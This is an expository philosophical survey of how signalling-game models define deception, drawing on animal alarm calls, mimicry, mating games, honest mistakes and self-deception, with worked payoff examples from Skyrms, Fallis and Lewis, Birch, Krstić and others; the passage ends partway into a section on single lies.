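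Godfrey-Smith also has an argument that doesn't depend on how people use the word. Monkeys respond to a false alarm because most alarm calls, or at least the ones that matter, come with a real predator. Honest calls maintain the system, and false ones would undermine it if they became common enough. Godfrey-Smith identifies deception with the undermining uses. In the mating game, the shared signal does as much to maintain the system in state 1 as in state 2, so neither use is deceptive.

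Fallis and Lewis agree about this signal but reject the general rule. They use the version of the game with signals T and A to show that misleading the receiver is neither necessary nor sufficient for undermining the signaling system. An amphibious female who sends T misinforms the male, but even if amphibious females always sent T, he would still do best on the beach, so the system would survive. When she sends A, she raises the probability of her actual type from 1/3 to 7/9, which is hardly deceptive. Yet if amphibious females sent A more than 8/9 of the time, the male would respond to it by choosing the water, and the system would break down.

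Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* identifies a related problem. It treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel, each with its own measure of the channel's distortion. Skyrms's definition classifies some ways of managing the channel as deceptive even though they are perfectly cooperative and exploit nobody.

Whether Skyrms has refuted Kant depends partly on how deception is defined. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis argues that the receivers in these games are only less well informed than they could have been, and that Kant would not have called this deception. But the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan use the word more broadly, so that preventing someone from learning the truth can count as deceiving them. Fallis accepts that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in this broader sense. Most philosophers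 use the narrower sense, and Thomas Carson calls preventing someone from learning the truth "keeping someone in the dark".

In the narrower sense, a simple argument supports Kant by showing that a signal can't misinform in every state in which the sender uses it. If misinforming means lowering the probability of the actual state, the signal would have to lower the probability of each of those states. But their probabilities add up to 1 after the signal and at most 1 before it, so they can't all have fallen. The Brier score gives the same result, because probabilities that match the real frequencies have the best possible average score.

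This argument assumes that the receiver's probabilities reflect the sender's actual strategy. If they instead reflect the behavior of the average sender, as McWhirter proposes, one sender could misinform every time, though the population as a whole could not.

### Misinformation as false content

On another definition, a signal misinforms when its meaning, or *content*, is false. Skyrms deliberately avoided this in 2010, wanting a definition that was "information-based, rather than depending on imputed propositional content that is false". The prior chances and the sender's strategy fix the probabilities, but someone has to decide what a signal means, and that choice can determine whether the signal is deceptive. For example, if a signal means only "I am the kind who sends this signal", it is always true, so it never misinforms by this definition.

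On Skyrms's account of content, a signal means that one of the states it leaves possible is actual. If there are four states, a signal that reduces the probabilities of states 3 and 4 to zero means "state 1 or state 2". Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that such content can never be false. A signal means that state 3 is not actual only if the sender never sends it in state 3, so the sender never sends it when that meaning is false. Vervet monkeys occasionally give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah, so on this account the alarm means "leopard or cheetah".

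Birch rejects the obvious remedy of lowering the standard so that a signal could mean "leopard" if it made a leopard 99% probable. A signal that makes each of two independent facts 99% probable makes the two together only about 98% probable, so under the lower standard it would mean each fact separately but not both together.

Shea and colleagues derive a signal's content from payoffs instead. Each player's baseline is what it would get on average if the receiver did the best it could without any signals. A state belongs to a signal's content if the sender uses the signal in that state and the receiver's response then gives both players more than their baselines. The idea is that these successes keep both players using the signal. Each such state is weighted by its probability given the signal multiplied by the smaller of the two players' gains, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.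 The account applies only to equilibria that some process of selection maintains, and only to signals that affect what the receiver does.

In Skyrms's mating game, the male's best choice without signals is the water, so the baseline payoffs are 4 for the female and 6.7 for the male. After the shared signal, the female gets 10 and the male gets 8, whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. The signal's content therefore includes both states with equal weight, and the signal means "terrestrial or amphibious". This is true whenever a female sends it, so Shea and colleagues call the case strategic withholding.

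They contrast it with a game in which males advertise their quality. A quarter of the males are high-quality. A male gets 2 if the female mates with him and 1 if she doesn't. The female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 if she refuses. Advertising lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males and a third of the low-quality males advertise, and females accept half of the males who advertise.

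After the advertisement, the probability that the male is of high quality is 1/2, so the signal rules out neither quality and has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. Without signals, the female would always refuse, so both baseline payoffs are 1. When a high-quality male advertises, the female averages 1.5 and he averages 1.25 after subtracting what he loses by advertising. When a low-quality male advertises, she averages 0.5, which is below her baseline. The advertisement therefore means "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male uses it. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she refuses. His advertisement also misinforms by an accuracy test, since it lowers the probability that he is of low quality from 3/4 to 1/2.

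The two approaches don't always agree. Shea and colleagues describe another game in which sender and receiver have identical payoffs, but the sender has only two signals for three equally likely states. The sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and the receiver responds with an act that has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is also 4, and since the payoff in state 2 doesn't exceed it, the signal means "state 1". By this definition, the signal's content is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, even though it makes the probabilities more accurate. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the signal would mean "state 1 or state 2" and would always be true. The false content doesn't make the sender a deceiver, because Shea and colleagues also require the sender to benefit at the receiver's expense. But the example suggests that false content and misinformation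 are different things.

Shea and colleagues acknowledge other problems. In some equilibria with costly signals, both players do worse than they would without signals, so no state exceeds the baseline and the signals have no meaning. In another game, the sender gains from a signal only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2, so they share no successes from which to derive a meaning.

Birch proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest *separating equilibrium*, in which the sender uses a different signal for each state. If the present game has no such equilibrium, the nearest one is found by making the smallest change to the game that would create one. In the game with the begging chick, honest begging is not an equilibrium, but it would be if begging reduced the chick's payoff by a little more than 0.2, the amount it gains by being fed when it isn't needy. If this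 is the smallest change that would work, begging means "I am needy", and it is false when the chick isn't needy. Birch uses a similar model, the Philip Sidney game, in which a needy or healthy sender asks a relative for water.

It isn't always clear which equilibrium is nearest, or what the states are. The vervets' call falls short of a separating equilibrium and can be false if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but it may be perfectly accurate if "large cat" is a single state. Birch calls this the partition problem and offers no solution, though it affects any theory that relies on a list of possible states, including Skyrms's.

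Skyrms and Barrett raise another objection. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 sends signal 2 49% of the time and signal 3 51% of the time. The nearest separating equilibrium may be one in which signal 2 stands for state 2. Signal 2 would then mean "state 2", even though the sender uses it only in state 3 and the receiver can therefore be certain of that state. Because the players have only common interests, Skyrms and Barrett's own account takes the meaning from the game as it stands and gives the more natural answer, "state 3".

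Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test doesn't count established firefly mimicry as misleading. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they also turn to content, proposing a new account of it on which the mimicry is misleading.

### What the receiver represents

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) hold that deception works by giving the receiver a false representation of the world or preserving one it already has, and that keeping the receiver from a true representation is not enough. This is hard to express in game theory, because its models contain states, signals, acts, strategies and payoffs but usually no representations. A modeller who uses only these elements will define deception by features that often accompany it, such as a lower payoff for the receiver, rather than by the false representation it consists in.

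Appealing to representations raises a difficulty, because Skyrms wanted a theory that covers receivers without minds. Artiga and Paternotte use "representation" loosely, for any state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, so an insect can have one. They accept that bacteria either have some minimal form of cognition or only seem to deceive each other. They also think the work of Birch, Shea and colleagues, and Skyrms and Barrett might explain what makes a representation false, so their objection is to definitions that use only the model's basic ingredients.

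One example is a double bluff. A speaker knows that a hearer distrusts them. The speaker believes a certain road is dangerous and says so, expecting the hearer to conclude that it is safe. The statement is true but the hearer ends up with a false belief, so deception doesn't require a false statement.

A true signal can misinform, which is a problem for definitions of deception based on the ordinary meaning of words, but not for a definition based on probabilities. Suppose the road is dangerous half the time, and the speaker says "dangerous" 80% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after the warning is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or about 0.27. When the road really is dangerous, the true warning lowers the probability of danger from 0.5 to about 0.27, so it misinforms the hearer by Skyrms's test and by both accuracy scores.

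## Why does an honest mistake not count?

A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm misinforms its neighbours, because the call makes a leopard seem likely when there is none. A monkey that gives the same alarm to drive away a rival misinforms them in the same way. Only the second monkey deceives anyone, so a definition of deception must require something besides misinformation.

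To exclude honest mistakes, the traditional definition requires that the deceiver intend to mislead, and Skyrms's requires that the sender benefit. Fallis and Lewis add that the line between deception and mistake must not be arbitrary. Intention and benefit both point to a mechanism that keeps a misleading signal in use because it misleads. A mistake is caused by something like fog or poor eyesight, not by its effect on the receiver.

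Definitions don't usually explain why a thing occurs. Fallis and Lewis concede that ideally a definition wouldn't need to, but they treat deception as an exception. Sunburn is another exception, because a burn that looks exactly the same but didn't come from the sun isn't sunburn.

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić (2025) observes in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that someone who deceives succeeds at something, whereas a mistake is a failure. The monkey that took a bush for a leopard failed to give a correct warning, but the one that drove away its rival did not fail at anything.

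### Two kinds of false alarm

A constructed example shows how much an honest mistake can have in common with deception. A sentinel bird watches the sky while another bird, the receiver, feeds. A hawk comes on 20% of occasions. The sentinel calls on 95% of the occasions with a hawk and 5% of those without, and the receiver flees at every call. Over 1,000 occasions, the sentinel calls on 190 of the 200 with a hawk and 40 of the 800 without. So 190 of the 230 calls are true, and a call raises the probability of a hawk from 0.2 to about 0.83. The birds are safer if they flee together, so a joint flight from a real hawk is worth 2 to each of them.

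In the first version of the example, the 40 false calls are misperceptions. The sentinel mistakes a pigeon for a hawk, both birds flee, and each loses 1 in feeding time. In the second version, the sentinel sees that the sky is clear and calls anyway. The receiver flees and loses 1, and the sentinel gains 3 by eating the food the receiver leaves behind.

| | False calls are misperceptions | False calls clear the feeding ground |
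|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hawk after a call | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Receiver's payoff from a false call | −1 | −1 |
| Receiver's total over 1,000 occasions | 340 | 340 |
| Sentinel's payoff from a false call | −1 | 3 |
| Sentinel's total over 1,000 occasions | 340 | 500 |

Everything on the receiver's side is the same in both versions, so a definition that mentions only the receiver's probabilities can't separate them. Adding the receiver's losses doesn't help. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a definition of this second kind by the biologists Lachmann and Bergstrom, on which a message is deceptive if its information has a negative value, judged only by the receiver's interests. McWhirter objected that this definition would also cover errors that hurt the sender, and the false calls in the first version are errors of this sort.

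The difference shows up when selection acts on how often sentinels call under a clear sky. Suppose a sentinel gets a payoff of 10 when the sky is clear and it doesn't call, so that a false call leaves it with 9 in the first version and 13 in the second. Suppose also that sentinels inherit their tendency to make false calls, and can make fewer without missing more hawks. The replicator dynamics then multiply the rate of false calls each season by the payoff of a false call divided by the average payoff.

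In the first version, the rate falls from 5% to 0.05 × 9 / 9.95, or 4.5%, after one season and to 1.8% after ten. In the second version, it rises to 0.05 × 13 / 10.15, or 6.4%, after one season and to 42% after ten if the receivers keep fleeing.

A receiver that flees at a call gains 2 if there is a hawk and loses 1 if there is not, so fleeing is worthwhile only while the probability of a hawk after a call is above one third. In the eleventh season, the rate of false calls passes 47.5% and this probability drops below one third. Receivers then do better to ignore the calls and keep feeding, so a false call no longer clears the feeding ground and selection stops favouring it.

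If calling also takes a little energy, false calls now become rarer. True calls do too, but more slowly, because selection acts slowly on a behaviour that almost every sentinel shares. Before long a call is worth heeding again, and false calls start to benefit the caller once more.

The effect of a misperception on the sender depends much less on the receiver. A sentinel that mistakes a pigeon for a hawk flees and loses feeding time even if its companion ignores the alarm. Selection therefore works against such mistakes whether or not a receiver responds, but it favours profitable false calls only while they fool receivers.

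Selection need not remove every mistake. Suppose that a sentinel can reduce its false calls only by waiting for a clearer view. A stricter bird makes 32 false calls in 1,000 occasions instead of 40, but it also misses 10 more hawks. It saves 8 and loses 20, so the less strict bird does better and the 5% rate remains stable. Selection sustains the caution that produces these false calls because that caution helps sentinels spot hawks. With perfect eyesight, the sentinel in the first version would make no false calls, while the one in the second version would make as many as before, because it already sees that the sky is clear.

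### When mistakes pay

Sometimes a mistake benefits the sender. Suppose that one of the sentinel's 40 misperceptions happens beside a rich patch of food, and that the sentinel notices its mistake before the receiver does and gains 3. The sender then gains and the receiver loses, just as in the second version. But the sentinel still loses 1 on each of the other 39 mistakes, so the average payoff of a mistake is (3 − 39) / 40, or −0.9. Selection therefore still works against these mistakes, and the lucky call is still an honest one. Cases like this are a problem for any test based on the payoffs of a single occasion, and Fallis and Lewis object to Skyrms's measure of benefit because a sender can satisfy it with an accidental signal.

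The sender might also learn from a lucky mistake. Fallis and Lewis, following Skyrms, model a sender's behaviour as a set of urns, one for each state, with a different colour of ball for each signal. The sender draws a ball to decide what to send, then adds or removes balls of that colour according to the payoff. Suppose the clear-sky urn holds 95 balls for silence and 5 for calling, and a mistaken call earns a payoff of 3. If the sentinel adds three balls for calling, its chance of calling under a clear sky rises from 5% to 8 in 103, or about 7.8%.

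Three of those eight balls are there because a false call once worked. After ten such successes, 30 of the 35 balls for calling are there for this reason, so it would be odd to keep describing the calls as mistakes. The first false call was an accident, but later ones are increasingly the result of earlier successes. No particular call marks the point where deception begins, which seems right for a habit that an animal picks up gradually.

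If the sentinel realises afterwards that there was no hawk, it can learn to call under a clear sky when there is food nearby. If it never realises, it can only learn from the reward to call more readily at doubtful shapes. It will then make more mistakes, all of them sincere as far as it can tell.

Whether these sincere mistakes can amount to deception depends on what maintains them. Suppose some of a sentinel's misperceptions raise its payoff by 3 and the rest lower it by 1. If more than a quarter of them raise it, mistakes are beneficial on average, and a bird with blurred vision outbreeds a bird with sharp vision as long as both spot hawks equally well. Selection then keeps the sentinels' eyesight poor, partly because receivers flee when there is nothing to flee from. By the argument above, this is deception, even though sentinels call only when they think they see a hawk. A sentinel doesn't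 need to know that its call is misleading, just as a predatory firefly doesn't need to know that its flash is.

An instrument or a sense organ that always errs in the same direction can still be making honest mistakes. Suppose a sentinel bird mistakes every kite for a hawk but never mistakes a hawk for a kite. An observer could predict its false alarms, but that regularity is not enough to make the signal systematic in the sense the definition requires. If the bias is simply how the bird's eyes work, or a side effect of never missing a hawk, the false alarms are mistakes however often they recur.

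Biased reasoning can also produce honest mistakes. Krstić discusses a psychological theory on which people demand strong evidence before accepting a belief that would be harmful if wrong, but very little before accepting its opposite, so their conclusions are biased toward the opposite. Krstić classifies the false conclusions as mistakes because the bias serves to avoid harmful errors, not to mislead anybody.

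The last kind of case is the profitable error that nobody corrects. Suppose a shop's price labels contain 100 random errors, half overcharging customers and half undercharging them. If nobody has noticed the errors, the overcharges bring in money but are still honest mistakes, because the money doesn't explain why they are there. Now suppose the staff look carefully for errors that lose money but rarely for the others, and so correct 90% of the undercharges and 10% of the overcharges, leaving five undercharges and 45 overcharges. All 45 overcharges began as accidents, but most have survived because customers trust the labels and pay. The uneven checking plays the same role as selection among the birds, even if no member of staff ever decided to cheat anyone.

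### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte (2018) define a state of an organism as deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in another organism and does cause one. The second condition excludes failed attempts.

On this account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts for the pumping. A thing can fail to perform its function, and a heart that stops is still an organ for pumping blood. When a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it mistakenly thinks a predator is near, the call misinforms the others. This honest mistake doesn't count as deception because capuchins have alarm calls only because the calls came with real predators often enough, so misinforming is not the call's function.

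A lie gets its function from the speaker's intention, much as the firefly's flash gets its function from natural selection. The account can therefore treat the traditional definition as a special case in which the function comes from an intention. It also covers a lie told only once, because an intention can give a function to a single act, whereas selection needs repeated acts. Unlike Skyrms's definition, it does not mention gains or losses, although Artiga and Paternotte expect that deceivers will usually gain.

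True and false alarms sound the same. If the alarm call's only function is to warn, then every false alarm is a failed warning, even one that clears a feeding ground. Krstić avoids this problem by tying functions to contexts. His main example is Kitui, a low-ranking male vervet monkey observed by the primatologists Cheney and Seyfarth. Kitui tended to give leopard alarms when a new male tried to join the group. The other monkeys fled up the trees, and the newcomer stayed out. On Krstić's account, the call's function is to warn when a leopard is present and to mislead when there is a newcomer but no leopard. If Kitui had called because he mistook a bush for a leopard, the call would have been an honest mistake.

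Krstić also separates the function of a behaviour from its result. On this view, a heart's function is to beat, and the result is that blood circulates. Likewise, the function of Kitui's call is to mislead, and the result is that the newcomer stays away. A western hognose snake misleads predators by rolling over and playing dead, and as a result they leave it alone. The result explains how the behaviour came to have its function, because playing dead would not have persisted if misleading predators had not benefited the snake.

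Because functions come from the past, it is unclear when a new misuse of a signal starts to count as deception. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. Under McWhirter's definition, which compares each sender with the average sender, this can count as deception straight away. Artiga and Paternotte disagree, because the misuse has not yet spread on account of its effects, and they liken it to a collective error. The approach of Fallis and Lewis seems to support McWhirter's answer. They accept that a misleading signal is no accident if the replicator dynamics are making it more common, and a profitable misuse would start to become more common at once. The two views agree about old adaptations such as the firefly's flash and differ only about the first generations of a new misuse.

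The opposite worry is that deceptive behaviour never lasts long enough to acquire a function, because receivers keep evolving ways to detect it and deceivers keep evolving ways around the detection. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a function can rest on recent selection, an idea they take from Godfrey-Smith. Feathers, for example, first regulated body temperature and acquired the function of flight later. A behaviour also doesn't have to spread to the whole population to count as an adaptation. Only some male scorpion flies pose as females, collect the insects that other males bring as courtship gifts, and then offer these insects to real females. Artiga and Paternotte still have no doubt that the behaviour is an adaptation.

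### Deception without signals

The function account also covers deceivers that send no signal. A stick insect looks like a twig, and birds that would eat it pass it by. Many biologists would not call its appearance a signal. Maynard Smith and Harper's definition requires that a signal evolved because of its effect on others and works because the receiver's response evolved too. Birds did not evolve a response to stick insects. They ignore twigs because twigs are not food, and the insect takes advantage of this. Similarly, some passion flowers bear structures that look like butterfly eggs, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae would eat the plants, avoid them.

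Krstić argues elsewhere that such cases are a reason to give up definitions based on signals, and calls the functional analysis "currently our best theory of deception". The main alternative Krstić considers defines deception as a kind of manipulation, but manipulation still has no satisfactory definition.

The sender-receiver model can cover more cases than this suggests. The two states could be "twig" and "insect", with the twig-like look as the signal and pecking or passing by as the bird's acts. The bird's probabilities then work exactly as they do for an alarm call. Artiga and Paternotte report that Fallis and Lewis take this approach in their later work and treat real twigs as "degenerate senders", whose interests never vary. Artiga and Paternotte find it more natural to start with mimicry and treat deceptive signals as one form of it.

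On this account, deception requires a false representation caused by a partial copy of a model, and causing it must be the copy's function. A stick insect copies a branch, and a liar copies what an honest speaker would say. The model doesn't have to exist. One moth's caterpillar resembles a snake but no particular species of snake, and a liar may copy a sentence that no honest speaker has ever said.

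Mimicry is not always deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one and avoids the other makes no mistake that matters to it. A moth that matches the bark it rests on is harder to classify. If a passing bird represents the trunk as free of prey, the moth maintains that false representation. If the bird represents nothing about prey, the moth only keeps it from learning that prey is there, which is not deception on this account.

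The argument about mistakes holds whether or not a stick insect sends a signal. A beetle that rolls in mud and happens to look like a pebble may escape a bird, but the bird's error played no part in making beetles look like that. Font (2018), in *Mimicry, Camouflage and Perceptual Exploitation*, includes the same restriction in the definition of mimicry, requiring that the resemblance evolved, or is maintained by selection, because it causes receivers to misidentify the mimic.

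### Can people deceive without meaning to?

Some philosophers hold that an honest mistake can be deception. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998) rejects the assumption that deceiving is intentional by definition. It appeals to ordinary English, in which "unless I am deceived" means "unless I am mistaken".

The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued for this view with an example that Krstić quotes. Mele believed that his son's keys were on Mele's desk and told him so, but the keys were somewhere else. Mele concludes that he unintentionally deceived his son.

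In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) wants to explain how real people deceive themselves. The traditional definition leads to paradox here. If deceiving must be intentional, people who deceive themselves have to believe the truth, plan to hide it from themselves, and then fall for a plan they know about. An account that doesn't require intention avoids the paradox. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is in love with his classmate Roz. She refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, and Sid decides that she is playing hard to get. His wishes distort his reading of the evidence, and he ends up with a false belief without having planned to.

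Krstić agrees that deception can be unintentional but thinks the keys are a bad example. Mele meant his son to believe that the keys were on the desk, so it was no mistake that the son believed this. The mistake was that the belief was false. Mele says that self-deception is not accidental, but Krstić replies that accidents and mistakes are different. Krstić borrows an illustration from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which two people keep donkeys in the same field and one decides to shoot his own. If he shoots his neighbour's donkey because he thinks it is his, he has made a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but it moves as he fires and he hits his neighbour's, that is an accident.

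By this distinction, Mele misled his son by mistake, and a person who means to text a smiling face but sends a sad one misleads by accident. Krstić denies that either is deception.

Krstić's own example of unintentional deception comes from Renaissance Venice, where some women used an extract of the plant belladonna to widen their pupils because wide pupils were fashionable. According to research that Krstić cites, people's pupils widen most when they look at someone they find sexually attractive. Krstić infers that wide pupils made these women more attractive by giving a false impression of arousal. The women could not have intended this, since they knew only that belladonna made them look beautiful. Krstić compares them to the firefly, which gets a meal by flashing without any idea of why it works.

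The example depends on why people admired wide pupils. If they did so for some other reason, perhaps only fashion, then the false impression did nothing to keep the practice going, and the women were not deceiving anyone. But if Krstić is right about the cause, the practice survived because it misled, and it is deception for the same reason as the second sentinel's false calls. This kind of unintentional deception is consistent with the argument against honest mistakes, which never required an intention. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić says more generally that deception need not be intended, but is never accidental or a mistake.

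Mele's example of the keys conflicts with the argument, at least in the choice of words. If "deceive" just means "cause to believe something false", then the mistaken sentinel deceives the receiver as much as the greedy one does. English allows this usage, but the two birds still differ, because selection makes mistaken false calls rarer and greedy ones more common. Anyone who adopts Mele's usage will need another word for the greedy kind.

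Krstić and Mele disagree more seriously about Sid. Krstić thinks that Mele's description makes Sid merely mistaken, because Sid's wish explains why he believes that Roz loves him but not why the belief is false. Yet Krstić still counts Sid as deceiving himself, because the function of rationalising the evidence in this way is to mislead. Krstić regards that claim about function as fairly uncontroversial, but Mele could answer that the function of rationalising is to relieve distress and that false beliefs are a side effect, just as false alarms are a side effect of a sentinel's caution.

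Krstić accepts that functions can be hard to identify in other cases. A man who ignores every sign that his wife married him for money may be misleading himself, or he may be avoiding something painful, as people look away from an unpleasant sight.

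## Must deception be the sender's best strategy, and can a single lie count?

Skyrms's definition requires the sender to misinform "systematically", which can be read in three ways. On the strictest reading, the signal must belong to an equilibrium, so that the sender has no better strategy to switch to. On a looser reading, the signal only has to benefit the sender enough to become more common. On the loosest, it only has to be part of a regular pattern, whether or not the pattern benefits the sender. Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's measure of benefit counts accidents as deception, and three of their examples help to settle how successful a deceiver has to be.

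### A misleading signal that does not pay

The first example, Game 2, is a variation on Skyrms's mating game with only two kinds of female, terrestrial and amphibious, in equal numbers. The female's payoff is listed first.

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Suppose that the females use three signals at the following rates.

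| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Amphibious | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Male's best response | Dry land | Water | Beach |

After signal 1, the probability that the female is terrestrial is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.375), or 2/3. The male then averages 6.7 on dry land, compared with 6 on the beach. Only amphibious females send signal 2, so he chooses the water. Signal 3 doesn't change the probabilities, so he does best on the beach.

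When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability of her true type falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so she misinforms the male. He takes her to dry land, where she gets 4 and he gets 0. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, where she would have got 0 and he would have got 10. By Skyrms's comparison, she gains and he loses, so the signal is deceptive.

But she could have sent signal 3, which misinforms nobody, and got 12. The average payoff of an amphibious female is

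3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5

Signal 1 gives her a payoff of only 4. Under the replicator dynamics, its share among amphibious females therefore drops from 3/8 to 1/3 after one season, while the share of signal 3 rises from 1/4 to 2/3. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading signal could be a mere accident, even though it passes Skyrms's test.

The misinformation then disappears whether or not the males adjust. If they kept responding as before, all amphibious females would eventually send signal 3. If they adjust every season, they will start to choose the water after signal 3, because it now comes mostly from amphibious females. Signal 1 is then the only signal that gives females any payoff, and by the next season every female of either type sends it. It no longer carries any information, and the males go to the beach.

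Fallis and Lewis also compare whole strategies, because a signal misinforms only as part of one. The strategy in the table earns the females 8.3 on average, compared with 6 for always revealing their type and 12 for always sending the same signal. Females who had been revealing their type would therefore have had a reason to switch to this strategy, and their misleading signals could be deceptive. Switching would have been a mistake for females who had always sent the same signal. Skyrms's test uses only the present payoffs, so it can't distinguish the two histories.

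Comparing whole strategies also has a drawback, because a strategy can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its misleading part. Suppose that terrestrial females send signal 1 80% of the time and signal 2 otherwise, and amphibious females send each half the time. Fallis and Lewis point out that signal 1 still passes Skyrms's test when an amphibious female sends it, although the strategy averages 5.8, less than the 6 from full disclosure. The shortfall comes entirely from terrestrial females who send signal 2, end up in the water and get nothing. The amphibious females average 2, and would get 0 by revealing their type.

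### A misleading signal at equilibrium

The second example, Signaling System 1.2, is the earlier version of the mating game with signals T and A. In this version, 7/9 of the signals from terrestrial females are T, and 7/9 of those from amphibious females are A. An amphibious female who sends T misinforms the male.

This time every female gets 10, the highest payoff in the game, because the male chooses the beach after T or A and the water after the aquatic females' own signal. If the females always revealed their type, they would get 2, 2 and 10, an average of 4.7. The male's strategy is also his best response to theirs, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis say this explains why the misleading signal persists, and they count it as deceptive.

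The explanation has a gap, because an amphibious female gets 10 from T but also gets 10 from A, which brings the male closer to the truth. Selection therefore doesn't change how often she uses T. The male goes to the beach because he would go elsewhere only if he were more than 80% sure of the female's type. He would also go there if both types shared one signal. The females benefit from his uncertainty, but they gain nothing extra by shifting his probabilities away from the truth. If the population drifted towards using T and A equally, the misinformation would disappear without changing anyone's payoff.

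Fallis and Lewis consider a related objection, that the population may have reached this equilibrium, rather than one without misleading signals, by accident. They reply that many of the game's equilibria involve misleading signals. Any rates produce such an equilibrium if both types send T between 1/5 and 4/5 of the time and terrestrial females send it more than twice as often as amphibious ones. This makes it unsurprising that some females mislead males, but it doesn't show that the signal stays in use because it misleads them.

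### A misleading signal that is spreading

In Game 3, the sender and receiver both do best if the receiver knows the state. The three states are equally likely, and the sender's payoff is listed first.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The sender has only two signals. Suppose it starts by using signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in the other two states. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1. It responds to signal 2 with act 3, which gives it an average payoff of 6, compared with 5 for act 2. In state 2 the sender gets only 2, but would get 5 by sending signal 1. Once a few senders do this, selection makes it more common.

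At some point, senders in state 2 will use signal 1 two-sevenths of the time. The receiver's probabilities after signal 1 are then 7/9, 2/9 and 0, the same as after T in the mating game, so the signal misinforms the receiver in state 2. Act 1 is still the receiver's best response. The senders' average payoff in state 2 is 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2, or about 2.86. Signal 1 has a payoff of 5, so after one more season its share rises to (2/7 × 5) / 2.86, or one half.

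This isn't an equilibrium, because the sender would gain by using signal 1 even more often in state 2. But selection is spreading the misleading signal, so Fallis and Lewis count it as deceptive. By Skyrms's test the signal isn't deceptive, because the sender gets 5 and would have got 10 if the receiver had known the state. But the sender couldn't have produced that outcome, because neither of its signals could have revealed state 2. When the sender uses signal 1 instead of signal 2, its only alternative, it gains 3 and the receiver loses 2.

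Measured by the logarithmic score, the misinformation ends once half the senders in state 2 use signal 1. Eventually they all do, and signal 1 then narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 2, which leaves the receiver better informed than with no signal. A definition that recognised deception only at equilibrium would miss this case, because the deception ends before the population reaches equilibrium.

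### Does deception have to be optimal?

Here are the three misleading signals side by side.

| | Game 2: signal 1 from an amphibious female | System 1.2: T from an amphibious female | Game 3: signal 1 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Sender's payoff if the receiver knew the state | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Sender's average payoff in that state | 4.5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Payoff of the best available signal | 12 | 10 | 5 |
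| Part of an equilibrium? | No | Yes | No |
| Passes Skyrms's benefit test? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceptive, according to Fallis and Lewis? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

Requiring an equilibrium would exclude too many cases, including Game 3 and the half-honest chick, which could always gain by begging more. Skyrms, quoted by Fallis and Lewis, observes that "a lot of life is lived out of equilibrium" and that deception helps to drive populations towards it. A new trick often works best before receivers have adjusted to it. An equilibrium does show that a pattern of signals can last, but in System 1.2 the pattern lasts even though the misinformation doesn't benefit the sender.

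A signal that is becoming more common is better evidence of deception, but whether a signal spreads depends partly on what other senders do. Suppose that both types of female in Game 2 send signal 3 only one time in eight. Terrestrial females otherwise send signal 1, while amphibious females send signal 1 three-eighths of the time and signal 2 half the time. The males' best responses stay the same, and signal 1 still gives an amphibious female a payoff of 4. The average payoff for amphibious females is now 3, so signal 1 spreads among them. It would be strange if an amphibious female's signal 1 were deceptive in this population and an accident in the other one merely because fewer of her neighbours here send signal 3, which has a payoff of 12.

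A sender can deceive even when honesty would have benefited it more. A swindler who cheats a customer out of £10, but could have made £100 by dealing honestly, has still deceived the customer. Birch takes a similar view of animals, writing that "a strategy need not benefit the actor who implements it". On this view, selection must have maintained the deceiver's strategy at least partly because of how receivers respond, but the strategy doesn't have to be the best one available.

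Fallis and Lewis do not require optimality either. They say that a sender can benefit in several ways that don't always coincide, and that it isn't yet clear how to state exactly when a misleading signal is no accident. Their examples are strongest against Skyrms's comparison, which counts Game 2 as deception but not Game 3. In Game 3, the sender gets its payoff of 5 only because signal 1 makes state 1 look likely. In Game 2, the amphibious female would have got 12 if she had not changed the male's probabilities, so misinforming him lowers her payoff by 8.

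### A lie told once

All of these tests assume many meetings, either between the same players or across a large group. Someone who tells one serious lie in a lifetime has no average payoff to compare it with, and the lie can't become more common.

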